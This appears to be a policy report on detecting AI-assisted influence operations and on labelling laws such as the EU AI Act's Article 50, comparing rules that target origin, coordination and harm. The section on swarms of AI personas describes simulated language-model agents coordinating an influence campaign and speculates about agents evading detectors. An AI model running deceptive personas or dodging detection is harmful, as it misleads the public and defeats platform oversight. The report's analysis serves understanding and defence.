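Comparing suspected accounts with ordinary users can change whether they appear coordinated. A 2023 study reported that thirteen states were deliberately working together in their influence operations on Twitter. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) re-examined this by comparing accounts that Twitter had removed and attributed to states with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. Some pairs of countries looked connected. Accounts from the Egyptian and Emirati operations, for example,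 retweeted and replied to Qatari ones fairly often. But ordinary users showed similar patterns, and no pair of countries differed significantly from them. For the Egyptian, Emirati and Qatari retweets, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about half the time (p = 0.49).

Lee (2025), in *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations*, reports that the team found no significant differences between state-backed accounts and ordinary conversation. But the tests covered only ties between different countries' accounts, so they don't show whether one country's fake accounts behave like ordinary users. They also don't prove that states never cooperate, although one of the researchers told Lee that the tests do. They may have missed a link between countries' operations, particularly ones as small as Qatar's, which had 29 accounts.

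### What varied wording hides

The simplest way to fake a crowd is to post the same text from many accounts. This is known as copypasta, and software finds it by matching words. Language models can write the same message in hundreds of ways. Alethea's *How Generative AI Is Being Used and Confused by Inauthentic Influence Campaigns* describes a network of at least 400 X accounts that promoted people and policies associated with the second Trump administration. Language models wrote subtly different versions of each message. Alethea calls this "PromptPasta" and considers it harder to detect than identical posts.

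Two reviews of the bakery, "Best buns in town, the queue is worth it" and "Waited twenty minutes at this bakery and would do it again", make the same point but share only the word "it", so a program that counts shared words would not link them. A program that compares meanings probably would, but it would also group reviews from real customers who liked the buns. Comparing meanings therefore catches some fake reviews that word counting misses, but it also produces more false alarms.

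In an earlier version of their TikTok study, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) found no suspicious clusters when they looked for similar transcripts. The published version found clusters through speech after requiring the same pair of accounts to post exact matches at the same moment at least twice. This strict rule excludes people who merely agree with one another, but it also misses coordinated accounts that vary their wording.

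Another response is to combine several weak signs. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, scored 353,223 Telegram and Reddit records on how varied the vocabulary was, how much posting came in bursts, how often phrases recurred across sources and how similar the messages were in meaning. They didn't try to identify AI text, because translation, paraphrasing and human editing make detectors unreliable. The pro-Russian Telegram channel Intel Slava ranked first in four of six sets of events. Rybar, another pro-Russian channel, ranked last in all six, largely because it posts in Russian and so shares few phrases with channels that post in English.

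A low score is therefore poor evidence of innocence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reported that ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar had produced material for Rybar's own channels and, apparently, for X and Telegram accounts with no open connection to it. A high score doesn't prove guilt either, because a channel can repeat itself in bursts without pretending to be anyone else.

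### What AI leaves visible

AI changes what fake accounts can say more than how someone runs a network of them. The accounts still have creation dates, followers and something to promote, and they have to act at roughly the same time to look like a crowd.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose operators made comments and cartoons for fake X accounts. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, then linked the fake X accounts to others claiming that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. None of these other accounts seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so looking for AI text would not have revealed the link. But they reposted the first group's material, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the quoting accounts dated from late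 2025 and had few or no followers.

OpenAI had an interest in exposing both campaigns, because one targeted it with these claims and the other criticised the data centres that AI companies depend on. It said that the posts about data centres exploited existing public concerns, and that some linked to legitimate news stories. The deception was that people in China were posing as worried Americans. OpenAI found that most posts in both campaigns got little or no response.

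Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Cheap Tricks*, a study of nine operations for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. They found that generative AI had mainly made influence campaigns faster and bigger, although researchers had expected it to make them more convincing. CopyCop, an operation linked to Russia, set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and sometimes left its AI prompts in the articles. A Chinese network that passed off state television reports as independent news left the broadcaster's logo on some of its pictures.

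These operations were all caught, so the sample probably overrepresents clumsy ones. Low engagement among exposed networks doesn't show that hidden ones also fail. Even within the sample, France's agency against foreign digital interference judged that one operation had achieved very high visibility.

Whether a post spreads seems to depend more on who posts it than on whether AI made it. In February, OpenAI reported that some posts from the same AI-generated batch got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and thought the popularity of the accounts was the likelier explanation. Giglietto's overview cites a study that found deceptive networks reached 37 million American Facebook users in 2020, before chatbots were common. Three networks accounted for about 80% of that reach, and most of it came from people outside the networks who reshared the posts.

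Using AI can even expose an operation. The February and June reports both describe operators who asked ChatGPT to edit internal work reports, so OpenAI learned of aims that outside researchers could not have found in public posts. A company can see such material only while operators use its service. The February report describes a Chinese effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts that also ran AI models on its own machines. OpenAI's model refused to help plan the effort's campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the operators appear to have gone ahead without it.

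### Fake institutions with real staff

Looking for matching posts works best against networks that post in volume. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations more broadly, as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics without revealing the true identity or intentions of the people behind them, so a single respectable-looking organisation can run one.

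In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian group that ran a research centre in Latin America through an invented person. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees did the centre's research in good faith, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. Much of what the centre published seemed to be their own work rather than AI output. The group did use ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see the group using it to produce campaign material.

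OpenAI put this operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, which ranks from one to six how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. OpenAI had never before disrupted an operation at that level. The June campaigns, which relied on AI comments and cartoons, were in Category One. Two reports can't establish a pattern, but here the operation that spread further depended less on machine-made content. An AI label would have been wrong on most of the centre's research, and a search for synchronised accounts would have found little in the work of people who really were doing research.

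### Swarms of AI personas

In the networks researchers have described so far, human operators mostly use AI as a tool for writing and drawing. According to Giglietto's overview, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn of more independent "swarms" of AI agents that keep up many personas across several platforms and adapt as they go. They worry that a swarm could fake the independent opinions that people partly rely on to form their own judgements.

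Such a swarm would threaten detection because each persona could have its own history, style and daily routine. There is little evidence on whether it would escape notice. Orlando and colleagues (2025), also covered in Giglietto's overview, simulated an influence operation with language-model agents. Knowing which other agents were on their team was enough to make the agents act in step, repeat one another's messages and amplify one another's posts. These patterns, which current detectors look for, were almost the same when the agents planned together.

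That is mildly reassuring, but agents told to avoid detection might behave differently. Accounts that spread out their posts and rarely support one another are harder to link, but they are also less able to create a sudden show of public support. Leaked documents suggested that the Chinese company GoLaxy wanted to run tailored, AI-driven campaigns on a large scale, but as of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence that anyone had done so.

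## What do current laws and platform rules target?

Some current rules apply because AI made the content, some because of how people behave online, and some because of the harm the content does. The bakery could be subject to all three kinds. If it advertises with a photorealistic picture of a bun that doesn't exist, EU law may require it to disclose that AI made the picture. If it posts reviews from twenty invented customers, it breaks American consumer rules whether or not a chatbot wrote them. An American employee who posts a fake nude picture of a colleague can go to prison under a law that also covers real pictures.

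### Two duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules based on origin. These rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI generators must make sure the output is "marked in a machine-readable format" and detectable as machine-made, according to the European Commission's *Article 50*. The duty covers text, images, audio and video, whether or not the result looks real. The company behind the image generator must therefore put an invisible mark on the bakery's cartoon rabbit.

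"Deployers", meaning anyone who uses AI professionally, must disclose deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles something existing, such as a person, place or event, and that someone could wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful".

In guidelines published on 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) interpreted "existing" broadly to include anything that could plausibly exist. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese in an advert are not deepfakes, but a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff is. So is an advertising image that makes a product look better than it is. A real car in front of a generated landscape is not a deepfake, provided the advert doesn't mislead anyone about the car. The bakery can therefore photograph its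 own buns and add a generated meadow without a label, but it has to label a generated bun that looks plumper than the ones in the shop.

This definition is closer to deception than "Made with AI" was, because the content must be capable of misleading somebody. The maker's intention doesn't matter, so the chief executive's avatar can be a deepfake even if she wrote the message herself and wants to mislead nobody. Content generally isn't a deepfake if its likely audience doesn't expect it to be authentic or truthful, as with ordinary special effects in a film. Deepfakes in the legal sense therefore include a lot of honest content, and a count of them, such as the one by Rijsbosch and colleagues, measures convincing realism rather than fraud.

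### Who doesn't have to label

Routine retouching needs no mark. The Commission's examples include spelling corrections, AI translation and the removal of dust spots from photos. Meta angered photographers in 2024 by labelling that last kind of edit. However, removing or inserting a person or object needs a mark if it changes the picture's meaning.

A larger exception to the disclosure duty covers people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes and spread them on social media. Someone who generates a picture of a flooded high street to frighten the neighbours has no duty under Article 50 to label it, although a bakery must label an AI-generated picture of its bun. People who regularly earn money from their posts count as professionals. In either case the AI generator should have marked the file, so a platform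 may still recognise it if the mark survives.

Makers of works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional must still disclose deepfakes, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This lighter duty covers a film with a digitally rejuvenated actor, but not a realistic AI video of Holocaust scenes shared on social media. Where a work both informs and entertains, the Commission wants the ordinary rule to apply.

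The duty is much narrower for text. It covers only text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or public safety, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a weather service must label an AI-generated storm warning unless both conditions are met. The review must address the substance and include at least fact-checking, so a spelling check isn't enough. If AI substantially changes an article after an editor approves it, the duty applies again.

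A label on such text should therefore mean that nobody checked it properly. Altay and Gilardi's participants assumed something close to this when they saw a headline labeled "AI-generated". Readers in the EU who trust a labeled article a little less may be right to do so, provided that publishers don't also label articles that their editors have checked.

The real flood photograph with the false caption falls outside Article 50 altogether, because nobody used AI to make it.

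### Dates, fines and the Code of Practice

Companies whose generators were already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The delay didn't apply to the disclosure of deepfakes. Nobody has to go back and label pictures or videos made before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National authorities do most of the enforcing. The grace period has only just ended, so it is too early to judge Article 50 by its fines.

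The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on 10 June that turns these duties into practical steps. Its drafters accepted that no single marking technique is good enough. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), companies that sign must use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark, and give others a way to check whether content came from AI. A separate part covers visible labels, for which the EU has designed icons.

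Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies, and companies that don't sign must prove that their own methods are adequate. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a signature isn't conclusive proof of compliance. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The published list of signatories doesn't include xAI, which makes Grok, or ByteDance, which makes the video editor CapCut. Those are large gaps, since Coignion and colleagues estimated that Grok Imagine alone produces well over a third of AI video clips. But the law also binds companies that haven't signed, and the Grok and CapCut files that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested in September already carried standard marks.

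Meta signed in July but warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days*. Meta has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable because people quickly stop noticing repeated warnings.

### Labelling laws outside the EU

In *AI disclosure label*, Rijo (2026) lists the EU, China, India and New York as places where at least some adverts must now carry a label. California also has a law, but it mostly concerns invisible marks. Some of these laws apply only to content that looks real.

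| Rule | In force from | Who has to act | Must the content look real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and users | No |
| India's amended IT Rules | 20 February 2026 | Online services that create or host the content | Yes |
| New York's law on synthetic performers | 9 June 2026 | Advertisers | Yes, it must give the impression of a human performer |
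| EU duty to mark | 2 August 2026 | Companies that supply generators | No |
| EU duty to disclose | 2 August 2026 | Professional users | Yes for images, audio and video; no for text |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Generators with more than a million monthly users | No |

China's measures come closest to requiring labels based only on whether AI made the content. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the measures in March 2025, requiring both visible labels and hidden metadata. Gao and colleagues described China as the only country with nationwide rules that require labels on all kinds of AI content in any public space online.

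China's measures also account for uncertainty, which the EU's label doesn't. A platform that finds an AI marker in a file's metadata must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no marker but the uploader has declared AI use, the notice says the content may be AI-generated. If the platform has found only other traces of AI, the notice says the content is suspected of being AI-generated. A photo wrongly flagged by a detector would at least get the weakest notice.

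In October 2025 the Indian government proposed broad rules requiring labels that cover at least 10% of a picture's surface. The narrower final rules, published in February 2026, require a prominent label but set no minimum size. They cover synthetic audio and visuals that show a person or event in a way people are likely to take for real, and they exclude routine editing. Large social media companies must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer.

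New York law requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously any synthetic performer they know is in an advert. It defines a synthetic performer as a generated figure that seems human but isn't recognisable as any real performer, so it covers invented people rather than imitations of real ones. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. If an advert for a useless cure featured a generated doctor, the seller would have to disclose that the doctor is generated, but stopping the sale would require enforcing a different law.

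California's Act requires the makers of large image, video and audio generators to embed hidden information about origin, provide a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. It does not cover text. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from January to August 2026 and extended it to large platforms from 2027 and to makers of cameras and phones from 2028. New devices must then let owners embed a record of where a picture came from, which would make it easier to prove that a photograph came from a camera.

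### Rules about conduct

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, public health, security and fundamental rights. They must also consider whether people are manipulating the service through inauthentic use or automation. This covers fake accounts and bots, whether a person or a machine writes their posts. If a network of fake accounts posing as neighbours spread the flood photograph, the platform would have to treat that as a risk even though the picture is real.

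The Digital Services Act also includes labels, but only in a list of measures platforms might take. The European Commission notes that the labelling item covers realistic pictures, audio and video altered with any tool. It would therefore include a manual Photoshop forgery, which falls outside Article 50, but not an unaltered photograph with a false caption. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the item isn't a direct obligation, although the Commission's 2024 election guidance recommends that platforms label such content and keep the label when people reshare it.

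The Commission has used the Digital Services Act against inauthenticity in two cases that weren't about AI labels. In December 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. The proceedings partly concerned how TikTok had handled coordinated inauthentic manipulation. A year later the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick, which users might take as proof that X had checked an account's identity.

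Since October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has banned businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. The rule also bans buying and selling fake followers and views for commercial purposes. It covers fake reviews whether AI or a person wrote them. A real customer who asks a chatbot to tidy up an honest review doesn't break the rule.

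The FTC has also moved away from policing AI tools. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce detailed reviews from very little input. In December 2025 it withdrew the resulting order and sent warning letters to ten companies about possible breaches of the review rule. The withdrawal followed a new administration's wish to lift burdens on AI, so it isn't evidence that rules about conduct work better. It does show that an agency can drop a case against an AI tool and still pursue the people who post fake reviews.

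Platforms had rules about conduct before they had AI labels. Meta has banned coordinated inauthentic behaviour since 2018, and other large platforms also forbid fake engagement and spam. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its rule against earning money from repetitive videos, which it now calls its "inauthentic content" policy. The rule covers mass-produced and repetitive material, whether or not it was made with AI. YouTube uses "inauthentic" more loosely than Meta does, since a channel can publish a hundred near-identical videos under its owner's real name without deceiving anyone.

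### Rules about harm

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or generated to look real. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Labeling an image as AI-generated neither exempts it from the law nor prevents the harm to the victim, because viewers can use a picture to humiliate someone even when they know it is fake.

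Gao and colleagues note that MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-made pornography, closed in May 2025, after the Act passed. The immediate reason was that it lost an essential service provider, so the closure is weak evidence of what the law achieved.

The EU's planned rules on the same abuse are based on both harm and origin. According to heise online's *AI Transparency*, EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to ban "nudifier" apps, AI tools that produce sexualised deepfakes. The ban targets the tools themselves because their purpose is to undress people in pictures, whereas people mostly use general image generators for other things.

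Impersonation and fraud laws are older and broader, and they apply whether or not AI is used. An FTC rule in force since April 2024 forbids posing as a government agency or a business, and American fraud law covers schemes that take money by deception over phone lines or the internet. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. Uploading the songs was legal, and the alleged crime was faking the listeners. The same plan with human-made songs would also have been fraud, though much slower to prepare.

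A political case from the same year shows how little the use of AI can matter legally. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million because the calls displayed somebody else's phone number, a trick much older than AI voice cloning. In June 2025, a state jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

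### What platforms ask for now

The large video and photo platforms decide whether uploaders must disclose AI use by how realistic the content looks, and don't ask whether they mean to deceive anyone. YouTube requires creators to disclose photorealistic content that they generated or meaningfully altered. TikTok requires the same for realistic-looking scenes and people, and accepts a clear caption or watermark as well as its own label. Instagram's requirement did not cover still images until the rules that Meta announced on 2 December.

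X had no such requirement when Rijsbosch and colleagues compared the policies in August 2026. It offered creators an optional label and applied some labels automatically, so its rules were the least demanding about the origin of content. It also prohibited a detailed list of synthetic and manipulated media.

X is now testing a more detailed label. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that in November its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed examples that indicate whether and how AI was used in a post and why X's system flagged it. Creators can use the explanation to dispute a label, and X wants to train the system on their objections. If it works, the label could separate a sharpened photograph from an invented one, which "Made with AI" failed to do. But X relies on software to judge how someone used AI, which is harder than detecting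 that they used it, and false alarms would affect honest creators.

YouTube's automatic labels for realistic video follow the same test as its disclosure rule, but its music label doesn't. In October, YouTube began putting an "AI" label on songs that its systems judge to be mainly the work of generative AI, such as those where a model created both the composition and the vocals (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*). The company says listeners want to know, a reason based on curiosity rather than fraud.

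In September 2025, Spotify banned copying an artist's voice without the artist's permission and announced a filter for spam, such as mass uploads and tracks cut short to collect more royalties. It also backed an industry standard that lets musicians show in the credits where they used AI, for instance in the vocals or the mixing, and said that doing so wouldn't lower a track's ranking. Spotify reported removing more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous twelve months. That figure covers all spam, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

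YouTube would label an honest AI song, Deezer would keep it out of its recommendations, and Spotify would leave it alone unless it was spam or copied someone's voice.

In July 2026 Google added a setting for declaring synthetic content across its advertising products, and a panel that shows viewers how an advert was made. According to Rijo, a guide by IAB Austria, an advertising trade body, concludes that the duty to label under EU law usually falls on the agency rather than its client. If the bakery hires an agency to generate the plump bun in its advert, the agency will probably have to make sure the advert has a label.

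Outsiders can see little of how platforms enforce these rules. The Digital Services Act obliges platforms to send their moderation decisions to a public database, but the database has no filter for labels. Of the four platforms Rijsbosch and colleagues examined, only Instagram's entries allowed a useful breakdown of decisions on synthetic media. These made up 9.3% of its decisions between January 2025 and September 2026, and in 99.97% of them Instagram had removed the content or reduced its reach. The entries don't show whether it did so because the content was deceptive, broke another rule or lacked a label.

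## Should rules target origin, coordination or harm?

If a country could have only one rule, it could target origin, coordination or harm. An origin rule would require a visible label on anything people publish that was made or substantially altered with AI. A coordination rule would forbid running a network of accounts while hiding that one operator controls them. A harm rule would forbid certain damaging acts, such as fraud, impersonation, misleading voters and publishing intimate images without consent. Real laws are narrower and have more exceptions, but these simple versions make it easier to see what each target leaves out.

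### Seven cases

The first two cases in the table are honest and the other five are deceptive.

| Case | Origin rule | Coordination rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bakery's labelled AI advert | Applies; the bakery complies and may lose a little trust | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply unless the picture cheats customers |
| A newspaper article edited with AI | Applies if the edits are substantial; readers may assume that AI wrote it all | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
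| One person's unlabelled deepfake of a candidate | Applies, if anyone traces the maker | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| A cloned voice in a phone scam | Applies, but the scammer ignores it | Rarely applies | Applies |
| A real photograph with a false caption | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply to a single account | Applies only if the lie does serious damage |
| A troll farm of paid people | Doesn't apply if they write their own posts | Applies | Rarely applies, because most posts are opinions |
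| A network of AI-run personas | Applies, but the operator ignores it | Applies, if anyone finds the network | Rarely applies |
| Honest people at risk | Anyone who uses AI for more than small edits | Fan clubs and campaign volunteers who act together | Satirists, and people who share a fake in good faith |

The origin rule applies to three of the five deceptive cases and to both honest ones. It would mostly burden honest people, because they would obey it. A scammer already committing fraud has little to fear from a penalty for a missing label, and adding the label would expose the scam.

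The coordination rule doesn't affect the baker or the newspaper, but it misses anyone who lies without a network. The harm rule covers the lone deepfake and the scam but does little about a fake crowd, because a thousand posts praising a politician may each be harmless. Together, the two rules cover four of the five deceptive cases and part of the fifth. The origin rule adds no further case, so its value depends on whether it makes those five easier to find or prove.

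Hand-picked cases can't show how often each kind of deception happens, but in the Community Notes data from X, the most common kind is a real picture with a false caption, which fits all three rules badly. Verdict describes a British example from 2024, a video of the Labour MP Rachael Maskell telling a crowd that the country must "keep going" with mass migration. It looked like an AI fake because her words and mouth movements didn't seem to match. It was real footage from a 2015 rally that people were presenting as recent, so a check for AI would have cleared it.

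### Real people with one script

Some campaigns could escape all three rules. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls cyborg propaganda. A campaign's app sends an instruction to thousands of supporters, and an AI model writes each of them a different caption in the style of their earlier posts. The supporters publish the captions from their own accounts. The description draws on marketing material, leaked documents and journalism. One platform, LogiVote, writes unique comments for users to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

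Each account belongs to the person it names, so there is no false identity to trigger the coordination rule. The posts are mostly opinions, so the harm rule doesn't apply either. The origin rule could require each supporter to disclose using a chatbot, but readers still wouldn't learn that one organiser had asked for all the posts. Kunst and colleagues say that in the EU, a campaign may not even have to disclose its use of AI if its staff edit the text.

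These apps also have an honest use. People who write poorly or have few followers can pool their influence, much as workers do in a union. Kunst and colleagues accept this argument if poor groups can get the tools on the same terms as rich ones, supporters can see who is behind an instruction and make real changes to the text, and the organiser is identifiable. They infer from how companies build and sell the commercial tools that these meet none of the conditions. Their main remedy is to treat the companies as political action committees, the American bodies that raise and spend money on elections and must report where it comes from. That fits the deception better than an AI label would, because readers aren't told who organised the posts.

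### The argument for targeting conduct

People who want rules to target coordination or harm start from what deceivers do. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) pointed out in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fact-checkers struggled less with deepfakes than with pictures taken out of context. They also argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Strong partisans and people who distrust institutions look for it and already find plenty, so making it easier to produce changes little. In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, the security expert Bruce Schneier agrees that technology isn't the main cause and describes sharing as a form of social signalling. Someone who shares a picture to show which side they are on may not care that AI made it.

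Rules about conduct also apply whatever tool someone used. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making each of the 39 deceptive examples without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video that the database listed as AI-made actually showed a hired actor. They also describe a video of the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi that someone edited to remove the word "not", so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. A rule based on origin would treat these fakes differently from AI-generated ones with the same false message, and a regulator would have to establish how a video was made before asking whether it deceived anyone. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, want voters and institutions to hold politicians to account "regardless of the tools they use".

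Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* warns of stigma, since calling content synthetic or manipulated may imply that it is deceptive when it isn't. In the labelling experiments, AI labels slightly lowered belief in true claims, which supports a mild version of this concern. It is also hard to say how much AI use should trigger a label.

Rules about coordination have another advantage. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking whether accounts are authentic and independent avoids having a central authority decide what is true. A harm rule sometimes requires such a decision. To punish the false caption on the flood photograph, somebody has to establish when and where the flood happened.

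Part of this case is out of date. Simon and Altay relied on figures from the 2024 elections, when Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Fact-checkers now encounter AI-generated misinformation far more often, so rarity is no longer a good reason to ignore it. The argument about tools still holds, because a lie told with AI is no worse than the same lie told with an actor.

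Cost is a stronger objection. The man who made the fake Biden robocall said it took him 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. One recording by an impersonator would have been affordable at a few hundred dollars, but a thousand different recordings at $200 each would cost $200,000, compared with $1,000 at the robocall's price. Kapoor and Narayanan's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats voice cloning as a new capability for scammers. Parents who think they hear their child asking for money can lose their savings in one call, so the scam doesn't need a large audience. A harm rule covers that fraud, but usually only after the victims have lost their money.

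### What an origin duty adds

Supporters of origin duties give several reasons for keeping them, and not all of these reasons support a visible label.

One argument for labelling AI content is a right to know, which Fisher defended as a duty on public platforms. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws, suggests that people who know political content is AI-generated may check its context and reliability before sharing it. The experiments give this little support, because plain AI labels hardly changed what people said they would share. Labels might still teach people over time. Government Technology reports Narayanan's view that they help people stay aware of how realistic synthetic media has become. Platforms could also let anyone who wants to know find out by tapping on a post, without showing everyone else a notice.

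A better reason for rules about origin is that they can give investigators evidence. Alistair Knott and colleagues argued in 2024 that media and search companies have a duty to use AI detectors, and that lawmakers should place duties on open-source generators too. Farid (2023) supported combining signatures on human-made content with watermarks on AI content, as partial protection. The March 2026 draft of the EU's code went further, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*. It encouraged companies to record which AI system produced a file, who provides that system and when the file was made. An investigator with that record would know which company to ask about the account behind a fake. A legitimate business, such as a bakery, would lose nothing, because customers can't see the record.

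These marks are easy to lose, and anyone running an open-source generator can switch off its watermark. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, cites tests in which attackers with full access to the system removed or forged such fingerprints more than 80% of the time. Marks will therefore help most against careless deceivers, such as the operators of CopyCop.

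Consent is a separate issue. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that intimate deepfakes do serious harm even if few people see them, and they want AI companies to pay for defences. Their model is Stop NCII, a service that lets victims get images removed from several platforms. This is a good argument for making the companies that supply the tools share the cost of the damage, but a poor one for labels, because labelling a deepfake doesn't make it consensual. In one of their election examples, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used an AI copy of his own voice to read typed messages to voters. A stranger could have made the same recording with the same tool, but without his permission.

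An origin duty is also easier for outsiders to check. Indicator and Rijsbosch's team could test platforms by uploading marked files and counting how many were labelled, but outsiders can't count the fake networks a platform has ignored. Facebook exposed the "Resisters" network through administrator records that outsiders couldn't see. Platforms also have a reason not to search thoroughly, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money, as Schroeder and colleagues note.

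Still, opening up the coordination data is the better answer to that secrecy. Schroeder and colleagues call for constant monitoring with public audits, and Kunst and colleagues want researchers to have a legal right to platform data. Both proposals could be misused. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms. Data that exposes a troll farm could also expose a protest movement.

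Finally, origin duties may make deception riskier. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote people rather than attack them, to limit legal and reputational risks. This suggests that people with a reputation to protect respond to the risk of exposure, though anonymous operators abroad have less to lose.

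A missing label may also be easier to prove than an intention to mislead. In the Biden robocall case, the rule against displaying a false phone number led to a fine, while the charge of voter suppression failed. But the number rule would have worked equally well if a human impersonator had recorded the message, so the case supports simple rules more than rules about AI.

### Certifying real pictures instead

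If most fakes will lose their marks, platforms could mark real pictures instead. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, proposed this at the end of 2025. According to Engadget's *Instagram chief*, he expects platforms to get worse at spotting AI as it improves, and thinks it will be more practical to "fingerprint real media". He suggested camera makers sign images as they are taken.

A camera that signs its photographs holds a secret key, a long number stored in a protected chip. For each photograph, it calculates a short code from the image and details such as the time and place, then signs the code with the key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, without learning the secret one. If somebody changes the image, the code changes and the signature no longer matches. Content Credentials use these signatures, and editing software can add its own signed notes.

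If the camera had signed the flood photograph's time and place, and the platform displayed them, readers would see that the flood happened six years ago in another country. Other checks on origin can't show this, and a bare "Captured with a camera" label leaves it out. But displaying the time and place can also endanger people, because a photograph that proves where and when someone witnessed a police beating helps the police find the witness.

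A camera's signature can't prove that the scene it recorded was genuine, because someone can point the camera at a screen showing an AI-made picture, or hire an actor. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that verified human origin may become a better basis than detection for rules about text, and that search engines could reward it. But a signature proves even less for text, because a writer can sign a paragraph that a chatbot wrote, and the signature would identify only the signer.

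Most cameras already in use don't sign pictures, and many people can't afford a new phone. Others remove the signed details to protect themselves, or use an app that strips them. As more genuine photographs are signed, a missing signature becomes stronger evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose that 1,000 genuine photographs and 50 fakes of a flood appear online, and that no fake has a signature. If a fifth of the genuine photographs are signed, 800 are not, and 50 of the 850 unsigned pictures are fake. That is about 6%, barely above the 5% for all the pictures. If 95% of the genuine photographs are signed, only 50 are not, and half of the unsigned pictures are fake. Readers then have good reason to doubt a genuine picture from a witness with an old phone, even though the witness has done nothing different.

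Readers may start doubting honest media too early. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study in which some people disbelieved such media because it had no provenance information. Suspicion is already growing even without signatures. Elmas studied a Reddit community whose members judge whether pictures and videos are real. Among 285 posts whose origin was known, the community called 55 of 166 real items AI-made and missed 24 of 119 AI-made ones. The odds of a real item being misjudged rose by about 16% a month during the study. People post items there because the items are hard to judge, so the error rate for ordinary pictures is probably lower.

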